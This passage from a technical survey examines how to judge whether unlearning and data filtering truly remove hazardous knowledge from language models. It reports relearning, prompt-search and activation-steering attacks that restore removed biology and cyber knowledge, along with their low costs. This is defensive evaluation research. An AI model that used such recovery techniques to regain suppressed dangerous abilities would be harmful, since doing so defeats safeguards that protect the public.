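Models recovered even more after RMU than after refusal training, which does not try to remove knowledge. Fine-tuning on a few examples unrelated to the hazardous material also restored most of the accuracy after RMU. Doshi and Stickland (2024) likewise found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method. Unrelated text is very unlikely to have taught the models hazardous biology, so most of the recovered answers must have come from knowledge they still had.

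Testing a model only by asking it questions can miss knowledge that further training would restore. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced Yi-6B's score on the removed material from 78.9 to 0. Adding examples to the prompt raised it to only 0.01, and other methods that didn't retrain the model also failed. Further training raised the score to 78.2.

### Comparing methods after an attack

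Che and colleagues studied eight unlearning methods and found that fine-tuning could undo leading methods within 16 steps. The table shows the highest accuracy they reached by altering each model's weights or internal activity. The original Llama 3 model scored 0.70. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that returned.

| Method | Unlearning score | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after best attack | Share recovered |
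|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 91% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 102% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 85% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 70% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 88% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 84% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 93% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 19% |

The unlearning score, which combines lost biology knowledge with damage to other abilities, poorly predicted how durable the removal was. The ELM model had the second-highest score but regained everything it had lost, while the RMU model had a lower score and regained less.

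TAR seems to be the exception, since its model regained only 19% of the lost accuracy. But the model may have relearned so little simply because it was badly damaged. Its text was often not fluent, and its score on a conversation test had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12.

Damage can also go unnoticed if it affects only subjects close to the removed one and evaluators test only general text. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, therefore test a model on three kinds of text: material it should forget, related material it should keep, and general text. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, RMU raised perplexity about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and about 100-fold on the related texts, but left perplexity on general text unchanged.

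Comparisons of relearning are also misleading if the models start from different scores. Suppose one method lowers accuracy to 30% and another to 45%, and fine-tuning brings both models to 60%. The first model has gained twice as many points, but both end up with about the same amount of knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions with nearly identical accuracy after unlearning. Its proposed addition to an existing method still led to lower accuracy after the kind of retraining that Deeb and Roger devised.

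Other recent methods also slow relearning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix as a whole during training instead of adjusting its entries separately. With every unlearning objective tested, this made removed text harder to extract after limited relearning. Combined with NPO, it kept the model close to one that had never seen the removed text. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but less well than retraining without the data.

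A higher removal score does not guarantee that the removal will last. On the smallest TOFU forget set, the method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and answer quality, while the next best of eight methods scored 0.83. Both methods did worse when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the forget set.

### Models that never learned the subject

Data filtering should resist relearning better than unlearning does, because a filtered model has less hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues found strong evidence of this when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, which has little to do with biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject did not improve.

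These models largely resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biological text, but that is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in their original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

They place more hope in the difficulty of obtaining suitable text, which they think might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation needed to reverse this filtering would cost less than $100. The two assessments are compatible because the second assumes that the text is already available. The protection therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to obtain the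 data and expertise.

Leaving data out of protein models offers less protection because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely affected most other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The tests measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

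O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by training models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to relearn. The models seemed to relearn slightly more slowly, but the false documents often increased their scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess the right options.

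Filtering probably works best when an ability depends on specific knowledge. A model needs precise facts to answer virology questions, and only a small part of its training data contains them, but it can produce toxic language without any such facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is one reason filtering toxic text has given much less consistent results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues note that, even for knowledge, it is an open question whether a model can develop a dangerous ability from harmless documents that pass the filter.

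### How filtering compares with unlearning as models grow

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods removed the same amount of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

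Two measures of this loss differ widely. An ordinary model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. But undoing token filtering took only 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering 1.5 times as many. A model thousands of times behind in its original training can therefore still catch up with a modest amount of fine-tuning.

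The initial scores would have been misleading here too. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it caught up sooner.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a larger gain from combining filtering with active suppression. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them for occasional gradient ascent steps throughout training. Ordinary training between these steps could repair damage to other abilities.

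The table compares four models with about a billion parameters. Loss is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the correct answers to medical questions, so a larger rise suggests that more knowledge is missing. The last column shows how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical research articles as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
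|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model seemed to have lost the most medical knowledge, but the model with suppression needed 14 times as much fine-tuning as the RMU model to restore that knowledge, and about 20 times as much as the model with filtering alone. In the smallest models, with 113 million parameters, suppression needed only about three times as much as filtering. The advantage of suppression over filtering therefore grew with model size, though the experiments stopped at a billion parameters.

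Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion in the model's original training. The advantage also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning, the models with suppression and those with token filtering ended up answering medical questions about equally well. Predicting research articles may be easier to relearn than answering medical questions, since part of predicting them is imitating their style.

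These numbers are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens of further training that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted, because the two studies measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions about biological threats, while Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did.

### Distillation after unlearning

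Filtering requires a developer to check the training data and train a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make removal similarly durable, starting from a model that had already learned the unwanted material. They first tested whether perfect behaviour after unlearning would be enough.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only, treating Korean as the ability to remove. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

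A third model started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs. It later learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The three models had behaved almost identically before the fine-tuning, so the difference in learning speed must have come from what remained in the first model's weights. The same pattern appeared with arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. These experiments are unusually clear evidence that testing outputs, however thoroughly, cannot establish removal.

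Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation. A developer can suppress an ability with an ordinary unlearning method and then distil the result into a new model. This can make unlearning more durable because the new model learns from the old model's outputs, which don't reveal the suppressed ability.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. After unlearning, they make a copy of the model and partly overwrite its weights with noise:

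new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the weights stay the same, and at α = β = 1 they are completely random. The damaged copy then learns from the outputs of the undamaged model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities to keep, or until the training data run out.

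A higher α made the models more resistant to relearning but increased the computation needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. This could be a major advantage when a developer cannot reliably identify every dangerous document.

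UNDO matched perfect filtering on the language and arithmetic tasks. On the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, it made a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters more resistant to relearning, but lowered its general knowledge score by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model needed more distillation, since the text they used amounted to only 0.015% of its original training data. Even with enough distillation, UNDO would at best produce the equivalent of a filtered model, which could still use the missing knowledge if a user supplied it.

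## Measures that could replace a count of removals

Researchers have proposed several measures that describe the model after a removal instead of the amount removed. They assess how much of the ability people can still elicit when they try hard, how much training would restore it, how far the model differs from one that never saw the material, what happens when its weights change slightly, and how much harmless knowledge it lost.

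### The highest score under a set of tests

An adversary needs only one way to reach a model's knowledge, so an average over many tests understates the risk. A worst-case score uses the maximum instead:

worst-case score = highest accuracy under any test in a stated set

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, measured this on the WMDP biology questions. They asked the questions plainly, then repeated them using three automated methods that search for prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. They also wrote 100 questions on harmless biology closely related to the hazardous topics. The table shows accuracy for three of their five unlearning methods, including SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

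| Model | Method | Plain questions | Worst case | MMLU | Nearby harmless biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
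| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |
| Zephyr-7B | SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 67% |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO score almost the same on plain questions, but their worst-case scores differ by 32 points. This supports a claim that RMU withstands these three methods better, but not that it removed more knowledge, because the RMU model also lost 20 points on MMLU and may have become bad at answering questions in general. On Zephyr, RMU did much less general damage, and its worst-case score was somewhat higher.

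A worst-case score depends on which tests it includes. For SimNPO on Zephyr, the worst-case score is lower than the score on plain questions, which should be impossible. This happened because Diamant and colleagues took the maximum over the three bypass methods and left out the plain questions.

Evaluators can also take the worst case separately for each question. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a question as answered correctly if the model gets it right in any of several rewordings, or when the prompt also contains harmless examples. This significantly raised measured accuracy on the removed material. The test is stricter, but it would be misleading with multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses randomly and independently on five versions of a four-option question gets at least one right with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. Open questions largely avoid this problem because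 a lucky guess is much less likely.

A test can also raise the score by supplying information. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an earlier experiment in which an optimised text of 100 tokens, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55%. They estimated how much information the correct answers and the added text could hold:

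answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

added text: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The text could therefore have held the answers itself, though it may not have, since the researchers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. But Feng and colleagues also produced such a text using a model that they had trained on the test answers. Adding it to the prompts of the original model, which had not been trained on those answers, raised accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. No one had removed anything from the original model, so this increase was not a recovery.

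Che and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when their best prompt attack raised the original Llama model's score from 70% to 75%. Running every test on the original model as well would help evaluators see how much of an increase comes from the test itself.

The answer format can affect the score just as much. In another experiment by Feng and colleagues, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took the most probable letter as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Anyone reporting a worst-case score therefore needs to describe both the prompts and the scoring.

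Evaluators may not need a very large set of tests. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models and found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in attack success, so many of the attacks gave overlapping information. This finding cannot show whether a new kind of attack would fit the same pattern.

### The training needed to restore an ability

Relearning cost measures the burden on someone who can change the weights:

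relearning cost = least further training that brings the model back to a stated score

The least amount of retraining that restores a capability is hard to find because it depends on the training text and settings. If an evaluator tries only a few combinations, someone else may find one that needs less retraining, so the measured amount is an upper limit on the true minimum. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining each model at several learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights. They reported the highest score that any run had reached after each number of steps.

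The number of training steps alone is not very informative, because one step may use four examples or 64. O'Brien and colleagues concede that relearning tests are difficult to compare between papers. They compared the number of different examples, the number of steps, and the steps multiplied by the examples per step. Their own test of 10,000 steps, the longest in this comparison, took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

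The amount of retraining needed to recover a removed capability also depends on the training text. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions, then measured how much of the original model's answers the retrained models reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows their results for gradient ascent.

| Removed subject | After unlearning | Closely related text | Less related text | Meaningless text |
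|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.122 | 0.310 | 0.167 | 0.155 |
| Famous people | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |

Closely related text restored the most in all three cases. For famous people the advantage was small, as the less related text, about car brands, restored almost as much as text about films and celebrities. Hu and colleagues' table shows that meaningless text lowered the score for famous people with all three unlearning methods, which contradicts their statement that retraining improved the score on every dataset even with barely relevant text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) also reports that retraining on the removed subject undoes more unlearning than fine-tuning on other subjects.

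Some of the accuracy that an unlearned model regains through fine-tuning may not reflect restored knowledge. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before the TOFU dataset existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although its original training data could not have included them. The questions must have shared patterns that helped the model choose the right option. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it had retained the knowledge.

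Retraining also tends to need fewer examples when they have the same format as the data used for unlearning. A developer who tests only one format may therefore overestimate how much retraining it takes to restore the capability. Even a careful measurement supports only a claim about effort, such as "these kinds of retraining failed within this budget". For an open-weight model, that may still be the most useful claim a developer can make.

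### Comparison with a model that never saw the material

A model trained without the forget set shows what the test results should look like if the removal succeeded. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for attempts to match such a model. They write the condition as

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Θ′ is the unlearned model, and Θ_R is a model trained only on the retained data. Training involves chance, so L stands for the range of models that could result. Dist is a chosen measure of the difference between the two ranges, and τ is the largest difference allowed. Researchers can compare either the models' weights or their behaviour.

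This baseline helps with the main problem of relearning tests. If an evaluator gives both models the same further training, any knowledge the training supplies should help both, so an unlearned model that improves faster than the baseline probably still held some of the knowledge it was meant to lose. Lee and colleagues found such a difference between two models whose outputs had been almost identical before this training.

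*OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses the baseline to test whether the measures themselves remain reliable after a model changes. ROUGE, which measures overlap with the original answers, scored 0.93 for robustness when the researchers stored the weights less precisely, but only 0.48 for robustness to relearning. Many unlearned models regained the answers faster than models that had never learned them, so their low overlap had been poor evidence of removal.

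The comparison can give different results on different datasets. *UNO* (2025) briefly retrained image generators on 20 examples of a removed category. Every unlearned model then produced fewer images of that category than a model never trained on it when the dataset was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, but more when it was CelebA, which contains faces. These were single runs, but they suggest that one dataset is not enough to judge a method. The MNIST results aren't necessarily better than perfect removal, because a method that blocks relearning may have damaged the model.

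Matching the baseline supports the claim that the influence of particular data is gone, but not that a dangerous ability is gone. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still answer questions about the removed data, either because the same information appears elsewhere or because the model can work out the answers from other knowledge. An unlearned model that behaves the same way fully meets their standard but may still be dangerous. They therefore say that WMDP measures suppression of a capability, not unlearning in their sense.

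The baseline can also reveal influence that a test of the forget set would miss. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. If the model now refuses those problems but is still better at mathematics because of them, the data's influence remains. To detect it, the developer would need to test the model on new problems and compare its results with those of a model trained without the data.

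When training a second large model is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues suggest using the last version of the model before the material entered training, repeating only the relevant stage of training, or running the comparison at a smaller scale. They want researchers to state which substitute they used and what it fails to represent. If no reasonable substitute exists, researchers can still claim that the model no longer discloses something under their tests.

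Tests that measure the removal of fine-tuned knowledge need few resources but may overstate how well removal works. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that models that handle both text and images forgot fine-tuned knowledge faster than knowledge from their main training. A mathematical argument in the paper helps explain why. Returning to the weights from before fine-tuning removes fine-tuned knowledge without any loss relative to that earlier model. There is no such earlier model for knowledge from the main training, and under the paper's assumptions, forgetting it always means losing some other knowledge.

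### Performance at nearby weights

A model may fail a test with its current weights but pass it after a small change to them. Zhang and colleagues call this shallow forgetting, and propose judging removal across a region of possible weights instead of at a single set of weights. They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

In the main experiments, researchers removed one of ten object classes from small image classifiers, then tried to recover it by adjusting the weights within a fixed distance. When they had removed the class by gradient ascent, or by a method that estimates how the removed examples had influenced the weights, recovery brought accuracy close to its level before unlearning. When they had removed it by fine-tuning on the data to be kept, the classifier's recovery was close to that of the retrained classifier at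 a distance of 0.4 and lower than the retrained classifier's at 0.8.

The results are evidence of how easily the removed ability can be recovered in these classifiers. Most of the classifiers' training data contained images that the researchers had altered to make them hard to learn from, though the results were similar for a class of ordinary images.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove three text-classification tasks from Mistral-7B, a language model. On one task, accuracy was 76.1% before unlearning and 66.1% in a retrained model, but between 79.6% and 80.7% after the three unlearning methods. This removal had clearly failed, even without a search of nearby weights. The model seemed to have forgotten another task, but modest changes to the weights restored it.

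Testing some nearby weights cannot rule out recovery at others, so Zhang and colleagues also give a probabilistic bound. An evaluator adds random noise to every weight, measures accuracy on the removed material, and repeats this many times. The bound is the accuracy that a share q̄ of these noisy models do not exceed, with

q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Here σ is the size of the noise on each weight, η is the largest shift the bound covers, q is the desired probability, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If someone shifts the weights by up to η and then adds the same kind of noise, accuracy stays within the bound with probability at least q.

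For a probability of 90% and a shift equal to σ, q̄ is about 0.989, so the evaluator needs the accuracy that about 98.9% of the noisy models do not exceed. For a shift of 3σ, q̄ rises to about 0.99999, and estimating the corresponding accuracy directly would take well over 100,000 noisy models.

The bound applies to noisy models, but an adversary who found weights that work would not add noise to them. The bound also becomes weak for large models. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of size σ on each weight moves the model a total distance of about √7,000,000,000 × σ, or 84,000σ, while the bound calculated above covers a deliberate shift of only σ. If the evaluator increases the noise to cover larger shifts, the model may stop working, and low accuracy on the removed material would then be weak evidence of removal.

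Distance is also an imperfect measure of effort. Some changes are small but hard to find, while ordinary fine-tuning may move the weights a long way with little effort. Rescaling the weights can change the distance between two models without changing their outputs.

### Loss of nearby harmless knowledge

Tests of general knowledge can miss damage to harmless subjects close to the removed one, so evaluators can measure that loss separately:

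collateral loss = accuracy on nearby harmless questions before − accuracy after

RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by about one point, but it lowered the model's score on Diamant and colleagues' harmless biology questions from 98% to 47%. Even on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, the score fell by only about three points. In cybersecurity, ELM lowered Llama's MMLU score by about six points and its score on nearby harmless questions from 97% to 38%.

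With only 100 questions per subject, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so these drops are much too large to be due to chance. The quality of the harmless biology questions is less certain. GPT-5.2 wrote them and other language models checked them, but no human expert reviewed them. Before unlearning, Llama answered all 100 correctly, compared with 69% of the hazardous questions. The harmless questions are close in subject to the hazardous ones but apparently much easier, and some may be guessable from their answer options.

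A fall in accuracy can mean that knowledge has been suppressed rather than lost, in harmless subjects as well as hazardous ones. After ELM, Zephyr answered 28% of the harmless biology questions correctly, but 93% when the prompt began with other harmless biology questions and their answers. It had evidently kept most of the knowledge.

Hu and colleagues measured the damage when one prompt combines a question about removed material with an unrelated one. Their score reflects how much of the original model's answer to the unrelated question remained. After gradient ascent on hazardous knowledge, the score was 0.234 when they asked the unrelated question alone and 0.056 when they asked both. For Harry Potter, the score fell from 0.311 to 0.142.

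These figures support the claim that unlearned models handle mixed questions badly, but they probably overstate how much of the problem is due to unlearning. An answer to two questions has less room for each, and Hu and colleagues do not report how much the original model's score would fall on mixed questions. They acknowledge that word overlap is far from a perfect measure, and they also give example answers. In one example, the original model began to answer the unrelated question, while the unlearned model gave none of the answer.

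When Hu and colleagues put terms from the removed subject into MMLU's wrong options, accuracy fell from 61% to 50% for RMU but barely fell for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. So no single test of nearby knowledge is hard for every method.

### Why a failed test does not prove absence

Every test of a model tries only some of the possible prompts, settings and training runs, so the highest score evaluators find can be lower than the highest score possible, but never higher. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case in which changing an unlearned model's internal activity, without changing its weights, raised its accuracy on WMDP biology to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have missed this.

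This lower limit applies to what a model can do with the test's help. It is a lower limit on what remained in the model only if the test supplied no relevant knowledge. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend memorisation tests in which the model has to produce a much longer text from a short prompt, because most of that text must then have come from the model. They regard a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present and a negative result as inconclusive.

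A model may also fail a test because the test prevented it from answering properly. SimNPO's Llama model scored exactly 24.67% under five of the prompting conditions that Diamant and colleagues tried, as it would if it answered every question with the same letter. Such a score is almost no evidence of how much biology the model knows.

Che and colleagues recommend testing models under harsher conditions than they are likely to face, as engineers do with buildings. In their experiments, fine-tuning usually restored more of the removed capability than the best prompt attack did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what someone with access only to prompts might achieve. This may not always hold, since a new prompt attack could do better.

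Static analysis, which searches a program for gadgets without running it, is also incomplete, since a scanner may ignore longer gadgets and shared libraries. But the analyst can state these limits precisely, search everything within them and extend the search later. With language models, however, nobody can say what share of the possible prompts or training runs a set of tests has covered.

### What evidence a claim of removal needs

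Feng and colleagues, who include three researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, make the most specific recommendations about recovery tests. They want evaluators to set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add to the model, though they admit that their own method of counting bits gives only a rough estimate. They also want results for several answer formats, because a model that can still produce the removed information in another format has not lost it.

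Yoon and colleagues say that a researcher who claims to have removed the influence of some data should explain where the comparison model came from, how far the unlearned model differs from it, and how both perform on other tasks. They also recommend recovery tests and new tasks that depend on abilities the data may have taught. These requirements suit a claim about deleted data better than a claim about safety, for which a developer would also need to show that the remaining ability is low enough.

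Both sets of recommendations come from research papers rather than official rules. They also conflict slightly with the advice to use the harshest tests available. Fine-tuning on a dangerous subject is a realistic test for an open-weight model, and it can show whether an adversary could obtain the ability. But it also gives the model a lot of new information, so a test that adds little information is better for showing whether the ability was still in the weights. A developer needs both tests to claim that the ability is gone from the weights and that an adversary could not obtain it.

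### When a count is informative

A count is informative when it shows that no component of an essential kind remains. The number remaining matters more than the percentage removed, because an attacker may need only one usable gadget. Even a count of zero is informative only if the inventory of that kind is complete, nothing else can do the same job, and nobody can put a component back.

TRIMMER removed all 11 system-call gadgets that a scanner had found in curl. This would rule out attacks that need a system call only if the scanner had missed none and neither a shared library nor another technique could supply one. Similarly, cutting every path that supports a fact prevents the fact from being deduced only if the set of facts and rules is complete, the fact itself is gone, and the user cannot supply a missing premise.

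Language models rarely meet the last condition, because a user can put almost anything in a prompt. A complete removal can still justify a narrow claim, for example that nobody can deduce a certain fact from the listed facts the model kept.

### Why counts are still worth keeping

Counting is quick. Brown and Pande's analyser usually takes less than 30 seconds, while the longest relearning test by O'Brien and colleagues took 17 hours. A developer can therefore count after every change and keep the slower tests for versions that might be released.

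Counts are also easy to repeat. The same scanner with the same settings will find the same gadgets in the same program, but attacks on a model often involve chance. O'Brien and colleagues ran each of their prompt attacks three times and reported how much the results varied.

This makes counts useful for checking that a removal step ran as intended. In the main phase of training, the keyword filter of O'Brien and colleagues let through 91.58% of the documents. If a later run of the filter on the same documents let through 99.9%, the developer would know that something had gone wrong, perhaps a missing keyword list, before paying to train a model. An unexpectedly high count can also be a warning. When BLADE deleted about 94% of sed, although the chosen function needed 92% of the lines, the count alone was a good reason to inspect the result.
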